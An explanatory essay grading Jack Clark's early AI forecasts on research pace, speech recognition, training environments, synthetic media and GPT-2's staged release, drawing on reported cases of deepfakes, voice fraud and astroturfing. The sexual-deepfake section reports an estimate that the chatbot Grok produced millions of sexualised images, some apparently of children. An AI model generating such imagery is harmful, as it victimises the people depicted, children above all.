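# How Jack Clark's early predictions about AI held up, 2015 to 2020

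## Clark's early writing and his claims about the pace of AI progress

Jack Clark is a British writer on artificial intelligence. He covered distributed computing for The Register and then, according to his newsletter's page, became "the world's only neural network reporter" at Bloomberg. He explained his departure in a message on 2 August 2016: "AI is more important than anything else" (reproduced in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). He joined OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, as strategy and communications director and became its policy director. He later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and helps run the company, one of the largest in AI.

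Clark started Import AI, a weekly newsletter, in 2016. In it he summarises research papers and comments on why they matter. From issue 17 he also included short fiction, often set in a named future year. Most of the research concerns neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. A generative model produces new images, sound, video or text resembling its training data. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write. A training environment is a game, website or simulation in which an AI system learns by acting and collecting rewards.

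A prediction about technology can be right or wrong about direction (whether the thing happened), timing (when), scale (how widely) and severity (how much harm or change it brought). Clark seldom gave a date or a probability, so timing is usually the hardest to grade. One exception was a wager about fake images, which had a deadline of December 2017.

Unlike Clark, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage put a percentage on each of his forecasts for 2017, so his accuracy can be scored in a way that Clark's cannot. He reviewed the results a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). He had correctly given an 80% chance that an AI system would reach a median score of 300 to 500% of a professional tester's across several dozen Atari games. He also gave a 70% chance of a superhuman score on Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game, which did not happen. His Brier score, the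 average squared gap between his probabilities and the results, was 0.22. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.

### A breakthrough year

Clark's Bloomberg article of 8 December 2015 was headlined "Why 2015 was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence". It was more an assessment of the past year than a forecast. A day later, 21st Century Tech's *Top Human Minds Meet in Montreal to Discuss Artificial Minds* (2015) agreed with Clark that the technology was evolving faster each year. Richard Mallah, in *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015* (2015), reported the same opinion from people in the field, and added that most new work built on results other teams had produced earlier that year. According to Fortune, Google had two projects using deep learning (neural networks with many stacked layers) in 2012 and more than 1,000 by 2016.

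The verdict that 2015 was a "breakthrough year" has held up on at least one technical ground. A Microsoft system built from "residual networks" won that year's round of ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, and Microsoft used the same design the following year for an advance in speech. Clark noted this reuse in issue 16 of *Import AI*. Still, "breakthrough year" is too vague to be proved wrong. A writer could have defended the same headline for 2012, when deep learning first won ImageNet, or for several years since.

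### Speech recognition

He had made a riskier prediction a year earlier. In *Speech Recognition Is About To Get Frighteningly Good*, a blog post of 27 December 2014 that he updated the next July, Clark repeated someone else's remark that speech recognition was where image recognition had been in 2011. He then made his own forecast that speech was "about to go through the same evolution". He told readers to expect voice-activated shopping assistants and devices that work well in loud background noise. His main evidence was Deep Speech, a system from the Chinese search company Baidu that was trained partly on 5,000 hours of recordings of 9,600 people.

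On the standard speech recognition test, progress was about as quick as Clark said. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported 94% accuracy on a standard set of recordings, no worse than professional transcribers, according to Scientific American. But the essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* points out that such tests are narrow. The best-known benchmark, Switchboard, uses 40 telephone conversations collected in 2000, and the essay compares claiming human parity on that basis to judging a self-driving car by one sunny day in one town without traffic.

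Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of 2017, by which he meant better-than-human results on about seven in ten recognised benchmarks. He marked the forecast false, citing noisy rooms, accents and people talking over one another, and blamed himself for trusting one optimistic expert. Clark had promised that speech recognition would succeed in noisy conditions. In July 2025, Tech Brew (2025) reported that IBM was still working on speech full of hesitations and repetitions. IBM was also exploring whether language models could help by supplying context, such as using the fact that a conversation is about golf to guess the spelling of "Jack Nicklaus".

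Clark had also written that computers would soon be adept at "hearing, understanding and anticipating" speech. A reader objected in a comment below the post that hearing words is different from understanding them, and that deep networks would never understand them. The distinction was sound, but "never" was too strong, since language models later learned a great deal about language from patterns in text alone. Clark was right about the direction of progress and, for clean recordings, about the timing. He was years early on noisy recordings, and the progress in understanding came from a branch of research that his post did not mention.

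### Faster, and for an unusual reason

Clark made his most direct claim about pace while he was still at Bloomberg, in *Why AI development is going to get even faster. (Yes, really!)*, a blog post of 3 April 2016. He argued that progress was about to accelerate because other disciplines were taking up neural networks and sending their own insights back. He set aside what he called the "typical reasons": more money, interest from giant companies, faster computers and cheap data.

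Clark took the argument largely from a book of interviews by David Beyer that he was recommending, but he endorsed the argument and added a "personal intuition" that deep learning would spread to more and more fields. He cited roboticists and a genomics company that were borrowing neural networks. He also cited researchers who were applying methods from other fields to neural networks. Risto Miikkulainen was using evolutionary computing to design them, and Benjamin Recht hoped to combine them with control theory, the mathematics behind aircraft autopilots.

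AI progress did speed up, but the best measure of it begins with models from 2019, so it cannot show whether the pace changed in 2016 or 2017, as Clark expected. That measure is the "time horizon", which the evaluation group METR defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes half the time. A constant doubling time would mean exponential growth, but the doubling time has shortened, so growth is accelerating. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November 2026.

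Clark's explanation held up less well. He had dismissed typical reasons such as hardware, but Brundage's Atari results are early evidence that hardware mattered. In 2016, the best median score without separate tuning for each game was about 150% of the human tester's. By the end of 2017, a system called Rainbow had reached 223% with comparable computing resources. A different system, Ape-X, reached 434%, but it used far more computing power. Better methods account for the rise to 223%, and a good part of the rest came from hardware. Marc Bellemare, the specialist who helped Brundage judge the results, thought the Atari score forecasts would have failed if computing power had been held equal. This evidence covers only one benchmark, but it dates from within two years of Clark's post.

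Accounts of the later period agree with it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress: pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data; reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward; test-time compute, in which it calculates for longer before answering; and scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. At least the first three use a lot of computing power. None of the four came from genomics. Reinforcement learning comes closest to supporting Clark, since his robotics example depended on combining it with deep learning.

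In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Jeff Dean of Google credits specialised hardware and free software frameworks for progress in the 2010s, and says the frameworks greatly increased the number of people who could use machine learning. This is close to Clark's picture of newcomers from every discipline, but the causation mostly runs the other way, with better hardware and tools leading to advances in other sciences. These accounts do not divide the gains exactly between computing power, data and algorithms, but they make it hard to argue that the typical reasons were secondary.

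Clark soon dropped the strong version. In the April post he had already made the spread of deep learning conditional on large datasets and powerful computers, and that autumn, in issue 10 of *Import AI*, he wrote that modern AI was "tremendously expensive" and that data was of little use without the hardware to exploit it. By November he was giving other reasons for acceleration, including reuse, as when residual networks moved from images to speech. The point about reuse has held up better than the idea about other disciplines, because it describes what happened when a single language model came to be used for translation, coding and many other tasks.

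Clark also took the growing number of parallel inventions as a sign of fast progress, citing very similar papers that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about two weeks apart. This is weak evidence, because more laboratories working on the same fashionable problems would produce more such coincidences even if progress stood still. He seems to have known that he lacked a good measure. In issue 21, dated 19 December 2016, he judged that development "appears to be speeding up", admitted that nobody knew how large the problem space was or where on the curve the field stood, and asked readers to email him better ways to measure progress.

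### The trillion-dollar unknown

In the April 2016 post, Clark also wrote that the most important problem was unsupervised learning, the "trillion-dollar (yes, really) unknown". He described it as computers learning about the world and carrying out actions "without getting explicit rewards or signals". Most successful systems at the time needed examples labeled by people. A network learned to recognize dogs, for instance, from thousands of pictures labeled "dog". Clark reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, was unsure how even to think about unsupervised learning but saw generative models as one possible route to it. Clark also noted that OpenAI had just hired Alec Radford, who was known for his work on image generators.

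Language modeling was an excellent choice of problem because the text supplies its own answers, so no labels are needed. During training, the model predicts a hidden next word, and its numbers are adjusted after the prediction is compared with the real word. This process repeats across billions of sentences. Radford became lead author on OpenAI's first GPT papers, which used this method.

The other half of Clark's description, about carrying out actions, has not come true in the same way. Models learned about the world by predicting text, without explicit rewards, but much of their skill at acting came from reinforcement learning, an older technique that does use rewards and that Clark wrote about a great deal after he joined OpenAI. Reinforcement learning drove the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon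 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Environments and datasets

Issue 19 of Import AI, published on 5 December 2016, opened with OpenAI's release of Universe, software that turned games, websites and other programs into training environments. Clark, by then OpenAI's communications director, explained in a guest post on the Kongregate developers' blog that the first release contained a thousand environments, many of them Kongregate's web games. He concluded from the effort OpenAI had put into Universe that AI's new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". He argued that datasets had mattered when researchers were training systems to classify inputs, but that they were now training agents, systems that act, which need environments to practise in.

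In issue 9, Clark expected an arms race to release environments and thought DeepMind would probably publish its three-dimensional world, Labyrinth. By issue 19, about ten weeks later, DeepMind had announced plans to release the code, Facebook had put out tools for training agents on the strategy game StarCraft, and Microsoft had adapted Minecraft. The forecast was small, but it quickly and clearly proved right. In issue 28, early in 2017, Clark wrote of "an era dominated by dynamic environments".

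That era did not arrive when Clark expected. From 2018 the leading systems were language models, which learned from fixed collections of text, the kind of static dataset he had said would matter less. In Issue 10 he had written only one sentence about WikiText, a collection of text for improving language models. In hindsight, it was more relevant to later progress than the StarCraft tools were. The "computation" half of his claim held throughout, since training on more text took more computing power.

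Environments had returned to prominence by 2025. Greenblatt describes large increases in reinforcement learning that year, and some of the environments would have been familiar to Clark. World of Bits, a part of Universe, was meant to teach agents to operate a computer and eventually to navigate the web. Almost nine years later, operating a computer had become a standard test of AI models. The best result on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over the period of a forecasting survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed.

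Clark did not foresee that training on text would come before practice in environments. Agents in 2016 learned their games from scratch, while those of 2025 and 2026 were first trained on an enormous amount of text, which made their practice effective. Clark was right about the long-run direction but early by most of a decade, and he was wrong to treat environments as an alternative to datasets, since the method that worked needed both.

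### Frameworks and chips

Clark also made two smaller predictions about deep learning frameworks, the free software packages researchers use to build neural networks. In 2016 nearly every large technology company was promoting one. In issue 6 Clark expected three or four popular frameworks and many less popular ones, as with versions of Linux. By issue 18 he had narrowed the number of popular frameworks to "one or two" and thought the winners would probably be decided in the next two years. He expected whoever controlled the winning framework to make money selling cloud services built around it.

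Clark was right that the field would concentrate, and roughly right about when. But he was wrong about the commercial logic, since PyTorch, the framework that came to dominate research, came from Facebook, which had no cloud service to sell. PyTorch was released to the public only in early 2017, after Clark had listed the contenders.

In issue 10, Clark wrote that graphics processors (GPUs), chips first designed for video games, would remain the standard hardware for AI "for years to come", despite the rival designs companies were trying. He was right, though Google's own AI chips are the largest exception. His forecast was cautious, and he did not suggest how much Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs, would grow.

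### The pace in late 2026

In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The exact figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, which is what matters for a claim that progress would get faster, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

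The gains are also uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and neither offers the automatic check that reinforcement learning relies on.

The same article mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Clark's April 2016 post does not include AI's contribution to its own development among the causes it lists. But in Issue 10, summarising a lecture by Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, Clark wrote that the next generation of software would take over some of researchers' intuition and design parts of AI systems itself. This passing remark may prove a better guide to the pace of progress than the reason he put in a headline.

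Other forecasters' records suggest how hard this was. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how she guessed in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

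Other reviews of forecasts qualify Todd's finding. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, with one clear underestimate, on a test of hacking skill. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own very fast scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Overestimating progress was easier a decade ago, and every one of Brundage's errors for 2017 was an overestimate. Clark's "even faster" claim had no date, so it could not be proved wrong in 2017 as Brundage's forecasts could, and it gets only limited credit for looking right in 2026.

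## Predictions about synthetic media

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Clark made four claims about synthetic media in 2015 and 2016, before the word "deepfake" was in use, and discussed the subject again when he testified before Congress in 2019.

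Clark made the earliest claim on 30 August 2015, in *Why Deep Learning Will Lead To New, Troublesome Art* (Clark, 2015). He expected a new kind of art that "may draw the ire of rights holders", and arguments about fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The post opens with a police-style raid on a Berlin gallery in 2017, which Clark labelled as fiction.

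In issue 4 of *Import AI*, on 22 August 2016, Clark discussed software for manipulating pictures and video, including Face2Face, which mapped a user's expressions onto another person's face. He wrote that such techniques would lead to "new forms of propaganda, art and, of course, memes". In issue 7, that September, he also considered sound, and wrote that propagandists could "eventually" produce a clip of Barack Obama calling for universal basic income, or of another leader declaring war. In issue 19, that December, he wrote that AI-generated imagery was on "a heck of a Moore's Law-style curve", comparing its progress to the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years.

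### Art and copyright

The AI-generated art that Clark predicted appeared quickly. His example was a method for repainting a photograph in the style of a given artist, and outsiders built their own versions within days of its publication. In February 2016, a picture that Memo Akten made with Google's DeepDream software sold for $8,000 at a benefit auction. In October 2018, Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500.

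The anger Clark predicted took longer to appear. Three illustrators sued the image-generator companies Stability AI and Midjourney in January 2023, more than seven years after his post. A judge let their main copyright claims go ahead in August 2024, and Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025.

Clark was right that deep learning's need for vast amounts of data would be a problem, because somebody owns much of that data. But he pictured individual artists collecting images they liked, as collage-makers on Tumblr did, and then sharing their "Neural Network recipes". The main defendants have been companies that copied millions of works.

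Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its models on their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a library of more than seven million pirated copies was not. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to settle the piracy claims before trial.

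Other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had made the wrong arguments. He thought that AI systems could flood the market with competing books, a worry Alsup had dismissed, and that in many cases this would make unlicensed training unlawful. Earlier in 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival search tool. That tool was not a generative model, so the ruling may not apply to generative models.

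European courts have also split. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. A week later a Munich court found OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised.

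Clark was right about both the anger and the fair use dispute. He gave no date, and nothing in the post suggests that he expected sums of this size.

### The falling cost of a voice

Clark based his forecast about fake audio on WaveNet, a speech generator from Google DeepMind. WaveNet produced 16,000 audio samples for each second of speech and predicted each one from those before it, so the network had to run 16,000 times in sequence. Clark called this "bloody expensive" and expected "optimization and hardware" to fix it.

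Clark's prediction came true in about a year. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of WaveNet that ran 1,000 times faster and took a twentieth of a second to produce one second of speech. DeepMind's engineers had trained a second network to imitate the first while producing all the measurements at once, and they ran it on Google's own AI chips. Google put the result into its voice assistant. Few of Clark's other predictions described so exactly how something would happen, or came true that way so soon.

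Synthesizing a particular person's voice also required a long recording of it, which Clark did not mention. DeepMind had trained its original English voice on about 25 hours of one person's speech. In 2023, Microsoft's VALL-E needed three seconds. VALL-E compresses sound into 75 frames of codes per second, then predicts the codes much as a language model predicts words. Because it has already learned from thousands of other speakers, it can continue speaking in a new voice after a short sample.

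Clark (2024), in *Import AI 377*, described VALL-E 2, the successor, which predicts several codes in one step and so runs even faster. Microsoft said that the system matched human speech and that the company had no plans to release it. Clark thought withholding it would make little difference, because showing that something can be done is sometimes enough to make it spread. He told readers to "expect someone to use this capability soon" and warned of a deepening "reality collapse".

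By then, Clark was largely describing something that already existed. According to Freethink's *Microsoft's new AI needs just 3 seconds of audio*, a web search already turned up a long list of voice-cloning sites and apps when the first VALL-E appeared. In January 2024, five months before Clark's comment, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice. *Learning to Not Believe Your Eyes* quotes the message: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". The man who made the recording told NBC News it took him less than 20 minutes and cost one dollar.

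### Image quality

The Moore's Law comparison is harder to test, because Moore's Law is about the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers can count. Clark judged progress by eye, comparing pictures that a new system had generated from captions with pictures from a year before.

The Fréchet Inception Distance is a rough measure of how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs, so a lower score is better. The best published score on ImageNet fell from about 27.6 in early 2018 to about 7.4 in early 2019, so progress was quick in the years after Clark wrote.

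People also have trouble telling synthetic faces from real ones. At the hearing in June 2019, the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, showed four portraits, none of them real, and asked which were real. In an experiment Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published in 2022, 315 people sorted real faces from synthetic ones and got 48% right, slightly worse than chance.

That result also shows a limit of the comparison, because the number of transistors on a chip can keep doubling, while a portrait that nobody can tell from a photograph has little room left to improve. Image generators instead improved in the range of pictures they could make. As The Atlantic's *We Haven't Seen the Worst of Fake News* (2022) explains, older generators needed separate training for each type of picture, such as a face in profile, while newer ones could draw two politicians in conversation from a typed description.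 Experts told the magazine that convincing video on request was probably less than five years away. In 2025, Google and OpenAI released systems that produce short, realistic video clips with matching sound.

### Clark's testimony to Congress

Clark testified before the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019 as OpenAI's policy director, and parts of his written testimony give the company's views. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) wrote that "the problems of synthetic media are going to get worse", which he called an uncomfortable truth. He wrote that few technical fixes would work in isolation, and that people would have to treat digital media as untrustworthy unless it carried some sign of authenticity from a source they trusted.

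Clark reasoned that faking media relies on a basic operation, in which a program gives one kind of material the properties of another, for example by putting one person's speech into someone else's voice. The same operation is useful in translation, medicine and design, so he expected researchers to keep improving it and thought nobody could ban it without stopping a lot of good work. While preparing his testimony, he looked online and found free deepfake software that would run in a web browser. When a congressman suggested that the technology would be available off the shelf at some point, Clark replied, "It already is" (House Intelligence Committee, transcript of *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, 2019).

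Clark told the committee that AI was "an accelerant" to a problem that had existed for some time. He was most concerned about cheap fake media in public opinion campaigns, which could deepen social divisions or destabilise a country.

### Elections and trust

Political fakes appeared, and some came close to the examples Clark had given in 2016. In March 2022 a video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, surrendering to Russia. The Atlantic reported that his head was too large and his accent was odd. Facebook and YouTube soon removed the video. In June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on stations in Russian regions near Ukraine, announcing martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin denied it the same day. The broadcast is the closest case so far to the false declaration of war in issue 7.

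The most disputed case is Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, an audio clip spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging it. His party came second, and many reports called this the first election swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik later argued that no evidence supports the claim, and that years of pro-Russian messaging and low trust in institutions explain the result better. Nobody measured how many voters heard the clip and changed their minds, so neither account can be proved.

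Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections, held in countries with about half the world's population. In half of the cases, nobody was trying to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from their government. For the other half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI and found that it would usually have been cheap. The database covers only cases that someone noticed and reported, but its editors were looking for the kind of fake that people had feared.

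The finding weakens Clark's claim that the forms of propaganda would be "new". That objection was already fair in 2019, because weeks before the hearing millions of people had watched a clip of Nancy Pelosi that somebody had doctored without AI. The harmless half of the database, though, fits the rest of his sentence, about art and memes, fairly well.

Deepfakes can make people distrust real recordings even if no fake ever changes a vote. In a footnote to his testimony, Clark pointed to Gabon, where suspicion about a government video of the ailing president had preceded an attempted coup. Danielle Citron, a law professor who testified beside him, calls the general problem the "liar's dividend", because once people know about deepfakes, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

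Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. In experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, the false claims won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. Most of the experiments took place before realistic AI video was common, so the result may not last.

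*How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023) sets out the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote's argument that fears about deepfakes rest on a mistake about how people decide what to believe. He argues that people seldom rely on their eyes alone, and that they also ask where a clip came from and check with others. The Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) is more pessimistic, because AI now produces more material than anyone can check, and much of it is hard to recognise as synthetic.

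These positions are closer than they look, because Habgood-Coote's argument works as long as people have someone reliable to check with. Clark, a former reporter, told the committee that fact-checking is slow and expensive, that fewer and fewer news organisations were doing well financially, and that most would not do the extra work unless somebody paid for it. This was one of his better observations, and it did not depend on any forecast about AI.

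### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Sexual deepfakes, the most common harm from synthetic media, had already been reported when Clark testified. Seventeen months earlier, Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* (2018) had described Reddit users putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Citron told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who went offline for months after a fake sex video of her spread to phones across the country. Neither Clark's written testimony nor his opening statement mentions sexual deepfakes.

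Later that month an app called DeepNude went on sale. It turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, did not work on men, and caused widespread outrage, as The National's *This is not Barack Obama* recounts. That autumn the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic.

AI-generated sexual imagery has since become far more common. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is based on a sample, but even if it were much too high, the total would still far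 exceed any count of political fakes.

In Clark's defence, the committee had asked about national security, but Citron answered the same invitation and began with what was happening to individuals. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, the first major US federal law against deepfakes, deals with her subject. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

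Clark did slightly better on fraud. He mentioned it once, in brackets, as an example of a problem with a non-technical solution: making phone numbers harder to fake would help stop telephone scams that use synthetic voices. Such scams have since become familiar. Auraboros' *AI and the Collapse of Shared Reality* describes calls in which scammers use a relative's cloned voice to beg for emergency money. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake. In 2025, somebody used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact foreign ministers.

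Reliable totals for voice fraud do not exist, because many victims never learn whether the voice was synthetic. Resemble AI put worldwide losses from deepfake fraud above $200 million for the first quarter of 2025, but it sells deepfake detection and has an interest in a high figure. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 to see how easy the crime would be, and found that four had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

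### What became of his advice

Clark's most concrete proposal was a labeling system. Phones and editing software would record where a picture came from and every change made to it, and social networks would show that record or warn that the origin was unknown. Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, the BBC and others later designed a very similar standard. *The Atlantic* noted that until nearly everyone adopts the standard, it mostly helps honest people prove that they are honest. Platforms have been slow to use it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real.

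He also wanted the government to measure how fast the technology was improving. He told the committee that officials could have been tracking progress for years because researchers published their methods openly. The United States and Britain did not set up institutes to test AI models until late 2023, and fake media is a small part of the institutes' work.

The bracketed idea about phone numbers became law sooner. From June 2021, American regulators required large telephone companies to verify the numbers that callers display. The fake Biden call still got through, showing the number of a local Democratic organiser. Lingo Telecom, which carried the call, had vouched for the number at the highest level of confidence without properly checking it, and in 2024 agreed to pay a $1 million fine.

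## GPT-2 and the predictions about language models

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Clark, Miles Brundage and five others signed OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), so its predictions belong to all seven.

The team had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. They filtered out junk by using only pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. They didn't train the model specifically to translate, summarise or answer questions, but it could do a little of each because people do all these things on web pages. Its perplexity was 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in long passages, where the previous record was 99. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next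 word, and people score about 1 or 2. About half of GPT-2's attempts to write about familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI expected models like GPT-2 to lead to writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation learned without matched examples, and better speech recognition. It said it could also "imagine" four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonating people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It gave no dates or probabilities for any of these uses. Because of the possible malicious uses, it withheld the full model and released one about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI called this an experiment and said that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could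 rebuild the model.

### The dispute

Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, told Clark on Twitter that OpenAI was hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, that Photoshop had done limited damage because everybody knew photographs could be faked. He concluded that OpenAI should release the model and let people get used to it.

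Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support. Someone had flooded an American regulator with comments against net neutrality, but the comments were so alike that they were recognizably fake. GPT-2 could make every fake comment different. Zelikman conceded to critics that the algorithm was hardly new and that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. He thought this made the result more important, since performance showed no sign of levelling off. He also expected somebody to publish a copy within months, and valued the delay mainly as practice for more dangerous models.

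Zelikman was right on both counts. The critics were right that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but "just more data and computing" was a poor reason to dismiss it, because that approach later produced GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions of GPT-2 over time, watch how people used each one, and share the largest privately with selected partners. It released the 355-million-parameter version that month and the 774-million-parameter version in August.

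With the August release, OpenAI described a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

OpenAI also found that software could identify machine-written text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, and estimated that a useful detector would need 99.9% or more. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time will catch 95 of those 100 but also wrongly flag 495 human-written posts.

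OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. Days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students from Brown University, published one they had made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November.

The accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Irene Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The researchers had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone do it. Readers gave the full model's articles a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. The Middlebury Institute, a partner that studies extremism, showed that the model could be retrained to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy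 and jihadism.

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student who meant no harm, gave the clearest demonstration of what Zelikman feared. He used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 fake comments to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, more than half of all comments received. People who later tried to tell his comments from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

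### Import AI on language models

Clark said less about GPT-2 in his newsletter than OpenAI, his employer, did. In issue 134, just after the announcement, he repeated OpenAI's description of the model, made no forecast of his own, and mostly wrote about how stressful he had found several days of arguing on Twitter.

Clark made his better predictions about language models in comments on other people's work. In issue 132, shortly before the GPT-2 announcement, he covered BioBERT, which Korean researchers had made by training Google's BERT language model further on medical papers. This training took more than 20 days on eight high-end chips, but adapting the resulting model to a particular task could take as little as an hour on one. He expected this pattern to repeat "in 2019 and beyond", with big companies releasing expensive models and everyone else customising them. He found it a little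 disturbing that research would depend on private companies' computing. Both the pattern and the dependence became standard.

In issue 138, that March, he wrote that if computing power was the main source of new abilities, AI strategy and geopolitics would reorganise around it "in coming years". The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and large technology companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

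By *Import AI 176*, late in 2019, Clark had begun writing fiction with GPT-2, which supplied 10 to 15% of a bedtime story about a lonely dragon. In that issue he wrote about trying AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the full GPT-2, and said he expected a range of "AI-infused paintbrushes" for different art forms from 2020 onwards. This forecast, one of his few early ones with a starting date, was accurate. OpenAI showed DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021, and image generators were in wide use by the end of 2022.

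OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020. Clark (2020) did not mention GPT-3 in *Import AI 200*, published eleven days later, but he advertised a job studying how AI researchers should publish risky work. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let a few vetted organisations use it over the internet. The newsletter Dynamically Typed welcomed this caution, citing Anandkumar's complaint that GPT-2 had produced "shockingly racist and sexist paragraphs" without anyone looking for them.

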